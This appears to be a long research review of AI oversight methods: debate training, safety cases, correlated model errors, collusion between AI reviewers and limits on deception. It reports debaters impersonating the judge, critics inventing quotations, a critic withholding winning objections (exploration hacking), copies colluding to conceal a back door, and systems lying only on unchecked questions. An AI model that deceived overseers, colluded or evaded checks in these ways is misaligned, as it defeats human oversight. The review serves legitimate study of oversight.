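Bob's critiques recovered 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's unaided verdict and training on the answer key. The researchers attach more importance to the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critiques, whereas without them it fell while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment has an advantage.

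The transcripts show how the judge went wrong without Bob. Alice learned to insert comments pretending to be the judge or Bob, and she did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't learn to impersonate anyone.

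An extra round helped when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts then held up better with a critique than without one, and better still when Alice could reply to the critique. With her reply, its final accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help the normal judge.

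In front of the weaker judge, Bob routinely invented quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. Even with the normal judge, the researchers had to limit Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote at great length, won almost every time and caused accuracy to collapse. The researchers conclude that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

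### Lying on instruction

The team also tested whether training could overcome an instruction to mislead. They told Alice to give wrong final answers, and in some runs also told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. At first Alice complied, sometimes openly, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later Alice stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as in runs without the instruction.

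This is some evidence that rewards can override a dishonest starting point. But Alice also stopped following the instruction when she trained without a critic, so debate wasn't necessary for the change. With the weaker judge and both debaters instructed to mislead, Alice's accuracy still recovered, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him. The researchers call the test mild. An instruction to mislead gives a model nothing to gain from lying, and correct answers were probably the easiest way to earn the reward. A model that had acquired the goal of getting a false answer accepted during earlier training might behave differently.

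Rewards also overrode an instruction to be honest. The researchers told Bob in some runs to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, and in others to make the strongest possible case against Alice. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did, and his behaviour was the same under both instructions. An overseer who rewards an honest critic for winning could make it dishonest.

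The experiment also shows that a system can identify a wrong answer and still struggle to convince a weaker judge. In a separate test, the team rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy.

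### Better answers with worse verdicts

In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-30B to propose and criticize solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They found reward hacking even though accuracy rose throughout training. Final accuracy was between that achieved by training without a critic and that achieved by training on the answer key.

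However, the judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps in the longer version of the game, where the critic spoke last. This was mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and then attack the same solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge as strong as the debaters developed the same problem more slowly.

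The proposer may have kept improving because a correct solution still had a slightly better chance of acceptance than a wrong one. So a contest can be useful for training even when its verdicts are poor evidence about individual answers. The evidence for this is thin. The main results come from a single training run per method, and the researchers put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. The DeepMind team adds that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which left little room to improve.

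It is also unclear whether the critic needs to be trying to win. In the DeepMind team's preliminary tests, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice brought no improvement. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, had a model generate up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and kept the ones that did best with the judge. This selection lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when a critic was added. Also selecting the critic's most successful speeches brought no statistically significant gain. If an ordinary critic works just as well, the benefit comes from a second look at the answer, and rewarding the critic for winning may only teach it to mislead the judge.

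Guan and Hou (2026) had less success with prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. In *When Debate Fails*, they trained models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with the smallest model, and the prover often produced parts that had little to do with the original claim. They see a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. But the prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show how a model that responded to the incentives would behave. Models of this size may have been too weak for the task.

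### Honesty or accuracy?

Wells and colleagues and the DeepMind team both counted how often the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, rather than measuring honesty. Wells and colleagues write that they would rather have measured truthfulness or honesty, but found these harder to define precisely. A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning, which the DeepMind judge was told to overlook as long as the final answer was right.

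The DeepMind team doesn't expect Bob to be honest. In their post about the study, they compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case he can regardless of the facts. He may lie, and they would still consider the debate to be working properly, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. Their method therefore isn't designed to ensure that at least one system is honest in every debate. They need the debates to make Alice's answers more accurate on average, and a dishonest Bob can help with that as long as his attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right ones.

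The test with instructions to mislead comes closest to measuring honesty. Alice could solve many of the problems she answered wrongly at first, so part of her improvement must have come from lying less. To find out whether she had become more honest in general, the researchers would have needed a test in which lying is useful, such as the MASK benchmark. Mathematics is poorly suited to such a test because a false answer is useful only for fooling the judge. The researchers list the effect of debate on deception as a question for future work.

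An overseer may still care most about accuracy on checkable problems, but that accuracy has to carry over to problems that nobody can check. The DeepMind team expects this to be difficult for open-ended or subjective tasks, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the problem already arises in checkable fields. When a judge without an answer key chose among several attempts at programming and mathematics problems, the judge favoured convincing answers over correct ones, even though the models received no further training.

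### A safety case that relies on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research by reporting false results. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument concerns accuracy more than what the agent believes.

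The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as possible, so neither could do much better by changing its approach.
2. When both play that well, the agent gives wrong answers to only a small fraction of questions.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debates continue to check the agent's work and the developers keep retraining it on the results.
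4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The safety case is meant to show that training will make both debaters honest. It doesn't assume that either one starts out honest, so it relies on the first two claims instead.

To support the first claim, the developers would have to show that training had found the best strategies available and hadn't just stalled. The DeepMind team had Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other, and found that neither was clearly improving after about 40% of training. This suggests that training had converged, but it might have converged on mediocre strategies.

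The debaters might also deliberately avoid certain winning moves so that training can't reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For instance, Bob might know an objection that would expose Alice but never use it, because he doesn't want people to learn about it. To the judge, he would look like a critic who had found no flaw. The developers therefore need evidence that the debaters aren't holding back, and the researchers don't yet know how to get it. One suggestion is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, Bob probably wasn't missing any strong objections. But this works only if the extra training can make him use objections he has withheld.

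The second claim requires a game in which both players do best by being honest. Wells and colleagues and the DeepMind team tested games that don't meet that requirement, since their critics gained by attacking correct answers. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, which has better theoretical guarantees but has yet to work in training. They also expect getting sufficiently accurate human judgements to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

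Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one session, and continued training keeps its error rate at 0.5%. It would make about ten mistakes. Since nobody knows which mistakes the judge will miss, the researchers assume that every one is as harmful as possible. The argument then holds only if successful sabotage takes well over ten bad actions and the agent can't spread them over several sessions. It fails for a task in which one false statement could do serious damage, such as declaring a program safe to install in a hospital.

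Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with 2025 techniques. The later training experiments support one part of such a case by showing that a critic can keep a judge's reward useful for longer, but they don't address the problem of withheld objections. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards.

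The incentive argument also depends partly on the systems already being disposed to honesty, which incentives were supposed to replace. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems are trying as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude, and to train them in a way that keeps collusion from developing. The developer still has to establish that the models were honest enough at the start, and can't use a debate between them as the evidence.

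## What does agreement or disagreement between models show?

An overseer who doubts that debate will keep two systems honest can use a simpler method, which is to ask both the same question and compare their answers. If the answers are incompatible, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may both be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats agreement as weak evidence that an answer is correct, and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should check. It describes a project in which language models translated software. One faulty translation passed every check and was discovered only because a second model, brought in to save money, behaved differently on one piece of the code.

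Different answers can be compatible. Two programs can do the same job in different ways, so disagreement within an ensemble is sometimes a false alarm. Even a real conflict doesn't show which model is wrong. The overseer still needs a test or an expert to settle it, but only for the answers in dispute.

Disagreement can catch errors that a model makes with confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, one model confidently but wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a second model that reads the answer gives "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, using the second model's probabilities to tell wrong answers from right ones scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing. The second model didn't have to be more capable than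 the first, and the gap in ability between them made no clear difference on that test.

### What silence is worth

Suppose two graders check claims, and each accepts 20% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues call this share false agreement and give a formula for graders whose errors are correlated. If the graders accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share that both accept is

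p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.25, this is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08, compared with 0.04 if there were no correlation. A modest correlation therefore doubles the number of false claims that go unflagged.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of one grader's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
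| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Now suppose that 500 of 1,000 claims are false and that both graders accept every true one. A single grader would accept 600 claims, of which 100, or 17%, are false. If the overseer keeps only the claims that both accept, 3.8% of them are false when the graders' errors are independent and 7.4% when the correlation between their errors is 0.25. With a correlation of 1, the figure is still 17%, so the second grader doesn't help. Agreement between the graders can therefore be some evidence that a claim is true, but how much depends on a correlation that the overseer can't calculate without knowing which claims are false.

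### Do better models share more errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, models choosing at random would agree a third of the time. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

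Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two unrelated models could easily pick the same one more than a third of the time when both are wrong. This matters more for explaining the agreement than for its consequence, because the overseer gets no warning whether the models share training data or were misled by the same trick question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers extended an older measure that counts only the agreement above this baseline, as a share of the most there could be. For example, if two models are each right on a random 90% of questions,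 both will be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they were instead both right or both wrong on 91%, they would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The extended measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

They also found that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key. A debate judge may well have the same bias if it resembles one debater more than the other.

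A higher correlation between models' errors doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through, because better models also make fewer errors. Suppose a newer pair of graders each accept only 5% of false claims, but the correlation between their errors is 0.6. Then 3.1% of false claims get past both graders, down from 8% for the earlier pair. However, comparing their answers exposes only 38% of each grader's errors, down from 60%.

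Gorbett and colleagues measured how often models agree that a false claim is true. They asked 15 open models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, whether each claim in a fixed set was true. On average, two models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims, partly because the models said yes too readily. When they adjusted for this, the figure fell to 13.3%.

They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. Two probes on different models wrongly agreed that a false claim was true 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' answers. Almost all of this improvement came from greater accuracy. The part of false agreement expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28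 for the probes. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer should therefore measure false agreement in the pair she plans to use, rather than assume that two models are independent because different companies made them. These models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, so a pair that reasons might do better. But the claims came from existing datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model checks another's writing.

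Measuring how often two models share an error normally takes an answer key, but contradictions can reveal some shared errors without one. Suppose the overseer asks both models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If the models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs of claims, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one, the overseer can identify 6 shared errors without knowing any arithmetic. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. After the adjustment for saying yes too readily, these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement between models' answers, depending on the dataset. They reveal least about the models an overseer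 would most like to use, because those models rarely contradict themselves.

### Adding more models

Enlarging a panel of models can add little evidence if its members tend to make errors on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

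All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A panel may still be the safer choice for an overseer without an answer key, because she doesn't know which member is best. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

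Voting added almost nothing in *SLMJury* either. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. These judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a solution matched it. Judges without an answer key might differ more, which would give voting more chances to correct individual errors, or they might share more misconceptions.

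Correlations between pairs of models can also miss the errors that all of them share. Suppose three models answer the same four questions and each gets two wrong. Model A fails questions 1 and 2, and model B fails questions 1 and 3. If model C fails questions 2 and 3, each pair shares one failure, but there is no question that all three fail. If C fails questions 1 and 4 instead, each pair still shares one failure, but now all three fail question 1. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

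*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this limit in general and shows that it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those. That is 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

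These studies all measure shared error, but their figures aren't comparable:

| Study | What it measures | Value if errors are unrelated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.33 on Helm | 0.60 on Helm |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce | 0 | Rises with accuracy |
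| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation between errors on false claims | 0 | 0.25 for adjusted answers |
| Kohli | Correlation between errors on all items | 0 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Correlation between hidden tendencies to fail | 0 | 0.78 |

Chen's figure is high partly because the method assumes that each model has a continuous tendency to fail on a problem and gives a wrong answer when that tendency passes a threshold. An ordinary correlation between whether one model is right and whether the other is, calculated from the same data, is only 0.53. The measure used by Kim and colleagues would always equal 1 on true-or-false claims, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. It also leaves out how often both are wrong, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

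The judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges give a report 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If it deserves a 7, one judge is a point too low and another a point too high. If it deserves a 4, all three are too high, by 2, 3 and 4 points. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so the overseer needs either an outside check on quality or an assumption about how the judges err.

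Shared errors do more damage when a system produces many answers and the overseer keeps the one with the highest score, because that selects for answers the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the winning score can overstate an answer's quality on average. Suppose each judge's errors are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the overseer picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers. The limit is then 3.0 points for one judge and 2.4 for the average of five, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 2.1. If the five judges' errors were independent, the limit would be 1.4.

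### When systems have a reason to agree

The shared errors discussed so far are accidental, but a deceptive system chooses some of its errors, and two such systems might choose the same ones. Suppose two systems review a program with a back door, and installing the program would serve both systems' goals. If both stay silent, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one reports the back door, it gets 4 because of the overseer's reward, and the other gets nothing. If both report it, each gets 1.

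A system that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is silent and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. But two copies of one model with the same instructions will probably make the same choice. If each takes this into account, it sees that it will likely get 3 by staying silent and 1 by reporting, so both stay silent. They don't need to communicate or trust each other. They may not even need to reason about it, because both copies have the same trained habits. If the installed back door were worth 5 to each system instead of 3, even two unrelated systems would each do better by staying silent if the other did.

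Simple learning programs have done something similar. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which competing programs set prices. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to collude. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easier when a few parties meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who stops cooperating. Two debaters that train against each other for thousands of rounds meet at least the first two conditions. Unlike the pricing programs, though, each debater earns its reward at the other's expense.

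Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects the problem to become much worse as systems improve. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he claims that people can't protect themselves by creating many equally powerful systems with different goals. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) explains one of his concerns, that such systems would cooperate closely enough to act as one. They might restrain one another but still treat people as an unchecked government would.

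Different goals wouldn't prevent this, because both parties to a bargain can gain from it. A system that designs machines and another that checks the designs could want different things, but both might do better if the checker approved a sabotaged design in return for a share of the proceeds. Human conspirators often fail because each fears that the others will cheat. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions two ways advanced systems might overcome that fear. They could inspect each other's code to see whether a promise was reliable, or each could work out that the other reasons as it does, like the two copies above. People can't reliably do either with such systems, so the systems could make bargains with each other that they couldn't make with people.

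Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, takes the opposite view, that an overseer can readily prevent question-answering AI systems from colluding. Collusion is fragile because every system must take part, and one that would be rewarded more for telling the truth may defect. It is harder to establish the more the systems differ in knowledge, roles and incentives. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of Drexler's report, examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system. People have an advantage because they decide which systems to build, what to ask them and what to reward.

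Suppose each of ten systems has a 90% chance of going along with a deception. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty systems, it falls to about 0.5%. If the systems are copies that all decide alike, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the systems being independent. But researchers usually test debate with only two copies of one model.

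The value of disagreement also depends on whether the overseer can check the dissenter's claim. If the dissenter can point to the line of code that contains a back door, one honest system among fifty is enough to expose it. But if the dispute is over whether a research plan will work in thirty years, the overseer has one system's word against that of forty-nine others, and she can't tell from the count which side is lying.

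Neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler has proved his case. Yudkowsky assumes that AI systems will be able to verify one another's promises, which ordinary collusion between copies doesn't require. Drexler assumes a diversity that current models seem to lack, at least in their factual mistakes, though two models could share many misconceptions without sharing any goal. For current systems, copies that behave alike are probably a more immediate concern than deals between unrelated systems.

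### Lessons from cartels

Competition authorities have long tried to stop rivals from cooperating, and Idowu and colleagues consider how their methods might apply to AI. One method is to reward the first cartel member to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. An overseer could likewise reward the first AI system that reports a flaw.

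The bonus for reporting first has to be large to work against copies. In the back-door example, a model that reports alone already does better than one that stays silent. But if two copies both report, each gets only 1 plus an even chance of the bonus, while each gets 3 if both stay silent. Reporting together is therefore better for them only if the bonus is worth more than 4.

Large bonuses also encourage false reports. In the training experiments, the critics were rewarded for winning and learned to attack correct solutions. The overseer could reward only reports she has confirmed, but then the bonus would give the systems no reason to report flaws she can't confirm.

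Punishment deters collusion if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain from colluding. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), which Idowu and colleagues also describe, pricing programs paid a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty rose, collusion almost disappeared. But an overseer can see a high price, while she can't tell from agreement alone whether two systems agree on a falsehood or on the truth. If she penalized agreement, she would also punish honest systems that were both right.

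She could also change the rules under which the systems meet. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others and win before they can respond. Similarly, she could have each AI system commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. This prevents systems from adjusting their answers to match, but copies that would have given the same answer anyway will still do so.

An overseer's best chance of breaking up collusion between copies is probably to add a model from another developer, since whatever made one company's models deceptive may be missing from another's. An outsider had a similar effect in the French mobile market, where three operators avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to compete. However, the family comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues concern honest mistakes, so they don't show whether another developer's model would be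 less likely to join in a deception.

Regulators also search companies' bids for patterns that real competition would rarely produce. An overseer could do something similar by planting flaws in programs and recording which ones each AI reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 flaws and their errors are independent, about four flaws would be missed by both. If both miss the same 15, she knows not to rely on their agreement that a program has no flaws, whether they are colluding or have the same blind spot. A small overlap is harder to interpret, because the reviewers might recognize which flaws were planted.

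## How must deception be limited for the inference to hold?

Planted flaws can expose a deceptive reviewer only if it can't tell them from real ones. Other methods of oversight also need some limit on what a deceiver can do, because a deceiver without limits could behave exactly like an honest system whenever anyone was checking. The limit might be on its computing power, the theories it may put forward, how often it lies, what it can fake, or how far its abilities exceed the overseer's. These limits support different conclusions, and some are much more plausible than others for AI systems.

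### Limited computing power

Daniel, the forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, can pass a wide range of tests by drawing his forecasts from the right lottery. The theorem guarantees that this lottery exists, but not that he could compute it. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) proves that for some tests, he could compute it only if he could also solve very hard computational problems.

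The 2006 version of the paper describes a test based on factoring. The tester writes 1 for each rainy day and 0 for each dry one, and reads the digits as a number followed by its possible prime factors. Suppose the digits encode 8,633, then 97 and 89. She checks that 97 and 89 are prime and that their product is 8,633. She then looks up the probability the forecaster gave those factors after 8,633 had appeared, and fails him if it was below 5%. If the digits encode anything other than a correct factorization, he passes.

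Clara, who knows the true probabilities, fails only when factors appear that had less than a 5% chance of appearing, so she fails less than 5% of the time. Daniel could be given any number, so he must always give the correct factors at least a 5% chance. Anyone could then factor a large number by drawing possible factors at random from his forecasts, and 60 draws would find the right ones about 95% of the time. Fortnow and Vohra think a fast method of factoring is unlikely to exist, so they conclude that Daniel would need computing resources that "beggar belief". They also describe a test that he could pass only by solving PSPACE problems, the class that debate can settle in theory.

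The tester needs little computing power for either test, which suits an overseer weaker than the system she oversees. But the tests offer protection only if the weather can encode hard problems, as Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge. Daniel can pass an ordinary calibration test with only his own record and a random device.

Stricter forms of calibration are harder to fake. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan, 2012) shows that, under a widely believed assumption, no method for achieving a smoothed form of calibration stays fast as the tester demands more precision and the number of possible outcomes grows. A tester can also check calibration only on selected days, such as those that follow two dry days. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) proves that if the tester may use every selection rule that a computer can apply efficiently, no forecasting method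 that lacks knowledge of the weather can pass on all sequences.

Limits on computing power can also make an honest forecaster fail. Suppose nature picks two large primes at random and reveals their product before revealing the primes. Once the product is known, the true probability of those two primes is 100%. A forecaster who understood exactly how nature chose the primes, but couldn't factor the product, would fail the test. Under the theorem, a forecaster counts as informed only if they can state that 100% probability.

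For AI systems, the main weakness of this approach is that it prevents bluffing but not lying. Daniel needs a difficult calculation because he doesn't know the answer. A system that has hidden a back door in a program already has the answer and can deny the back door exists without calculating anything. If a system correctly factors a number, an overseer learns that it can factor, but not whether it will report a back door.

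### A limited range of theories

A tester can also restrict Daniel by accepting only forecasts that fit a theory of the weather. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day but doesn't know what it is. She asks each forecaster to name that chance at the start. Daniel can no longer pass by announcing the frequency of rain so far, because a forecast that changes from day to day doesn't fit the theory.

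The tester can make that forbidden forecast herself and use it as a rival. She starts by treating every chance of rain from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k rainy days out of n, Bayes' rule gives her a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the next day. Suppose the true chance is 60% and it rains on 120 of 200 days. Clara's forecast of 60% gave this weather about 12 times the probability that the tester's forecasts did, so Clara passes. If Daniel had said 50%, his forecast would have given it only about a fifth of the tester's probability, and he would fail. Daniel could pass with a lucky guess, but however he randomizes his answer, there is some true chance of rain for which he will almost certainly fail if the test runs long enough.

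This comparative test can certify a forecaster because the tester knows enough about the weather to build a rival that an uninformed forecaster can't reliably beat.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, found the exact condition under which such a test exists. The tester takes a weighted average of all the permitted theories. She can test forecasters reliably if and only if some choice of weights makes the averaged forecast almost completely different from every permitted theory. This means that each theory gives some event a probability close to one, while the average gives that event a probability close to zero. In the example, the theory that the chance is 60% implies that it will rain on exactly 60% of days in the long run. The averaged forecast spreads its probability evenly over all frequencies, so it gives a frequency of exactly 60% a probability of zero.

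The condition fails if there are too few theories. Daniel can pick one at random and be right half the time if there are two, or one time in ten if there are ten. Whether a program contains a back door has only two possible answers, so restricting the theories to those answers gives the overseer little protection. The condition also fails if every permitted theory is close to a single baseline, because their average is then close to it too. The condition holds for theories in which tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather, provided the tester allows every possible form of that dependence.

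A tester with the wrong theory will reject informed forecasters. If the chance of rain depends on the previous day's weather, Clara will say so, and a tester who expects a constant chance will dismiss her. This problem is especially serious for an overseer of AI systems, because part of the reason to consult a more capable system is that it may know things that don't fit the overseer's theories.

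Stewart also uses the tester's beliefs but doesn't forbid any forecasts. To pass, an expert must do better than the tester's own forecasts in the long run and keep disagreeing with them substantially. The second requirement stops Daniel from gaining an early lead by luck and then copying the tester to keep it. An informed expert may fail if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities herself, but then she has little need for an expert. The guarantee applies only to an endless series of forecasts, though.

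### Rare lies

Overseers often rely on random checks, which work well against a system that lies often but can easily miss rare lies. Suppose a system lies on 1 question in 1,000 and the overseer checks 100 of its answers at random. The chance that all 100 are honest is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so she has only a 9.5% chance of finding a lie. She would need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

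If the system lies only on questions outside the checks, a person checking its answers will never find a lie, however many she checks. A system that recognizes checks imperfectly is still unlikely to be caught if it lies rarely. Suppose it mistakes a checked question for an unchecked one 5% of the time, and lies on one in 1,000 of the questions it takes to be unchecked. Then 100 checks have about a 0.5% chance of finding a lie. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use well above chance, so this is a practical concern.

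A low rate of lying gives little assurance if the lies fall on the questions that matter most, as with the average guarantee for prover-estimator debate. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and lies only about the ten that determine whether hospitals install new software. An overseer who checks 100 answers at random has only about a 10% chance of checking any of those ten. If she checks those ten instead, she catches every lie with a tenth as many checks. Overseers should therefore focus on the questions where a lie would do the most damage, although this requires them to recognize those questions and be able to check the answers.

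A second AI system could help because it can examine every answer. Suppose ten of 10,000 answers are lies, and an honest critic objects to 90% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers. It raises about 109 objections, and the overseer can find nine lies by checking them. Checking 109 random answers would find about 0.1 lies on average. This advantage disappears if the critic shares the first system's reason to hide the lies or if the overseer can't settle the critic's objections.

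Random checks are better at stopping schemes that need many lies than schemes that need few. If the overseer checks 1% of answers and the system can't tell which, a scheme that takes 300 lies has about a 95% chance of being caught, while one that takes a single lie has a 1% chance.

### Evidence that nobody can invent

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties who try to influence a decision maker and can withhold evidence but can't invent it. Suppose Alice wants a hospital to install a program that has passed 17 tests and failed three. She can leave out results but can't alter them. If the decision maker knows there were 20 tests and counts every missing result as a failure, Alice gains nothing by hiding the three failures. A sceptical, well-informed decision maker therefore doesn't need a second party.

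If the judge doesn't know how many tests there were, Alice can show only the 17 passes. But if Bob has the same results and wants the hospital to reject the program, he will show the three failures. The judge will then see all 20 results without having to know how many there were or suspect anyone of hiding them. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties isn't generally enough to inform such a judge, but can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. For any mistaken conclusion the judge might reach, someone must have the evidence to correct it and a reason to use it.

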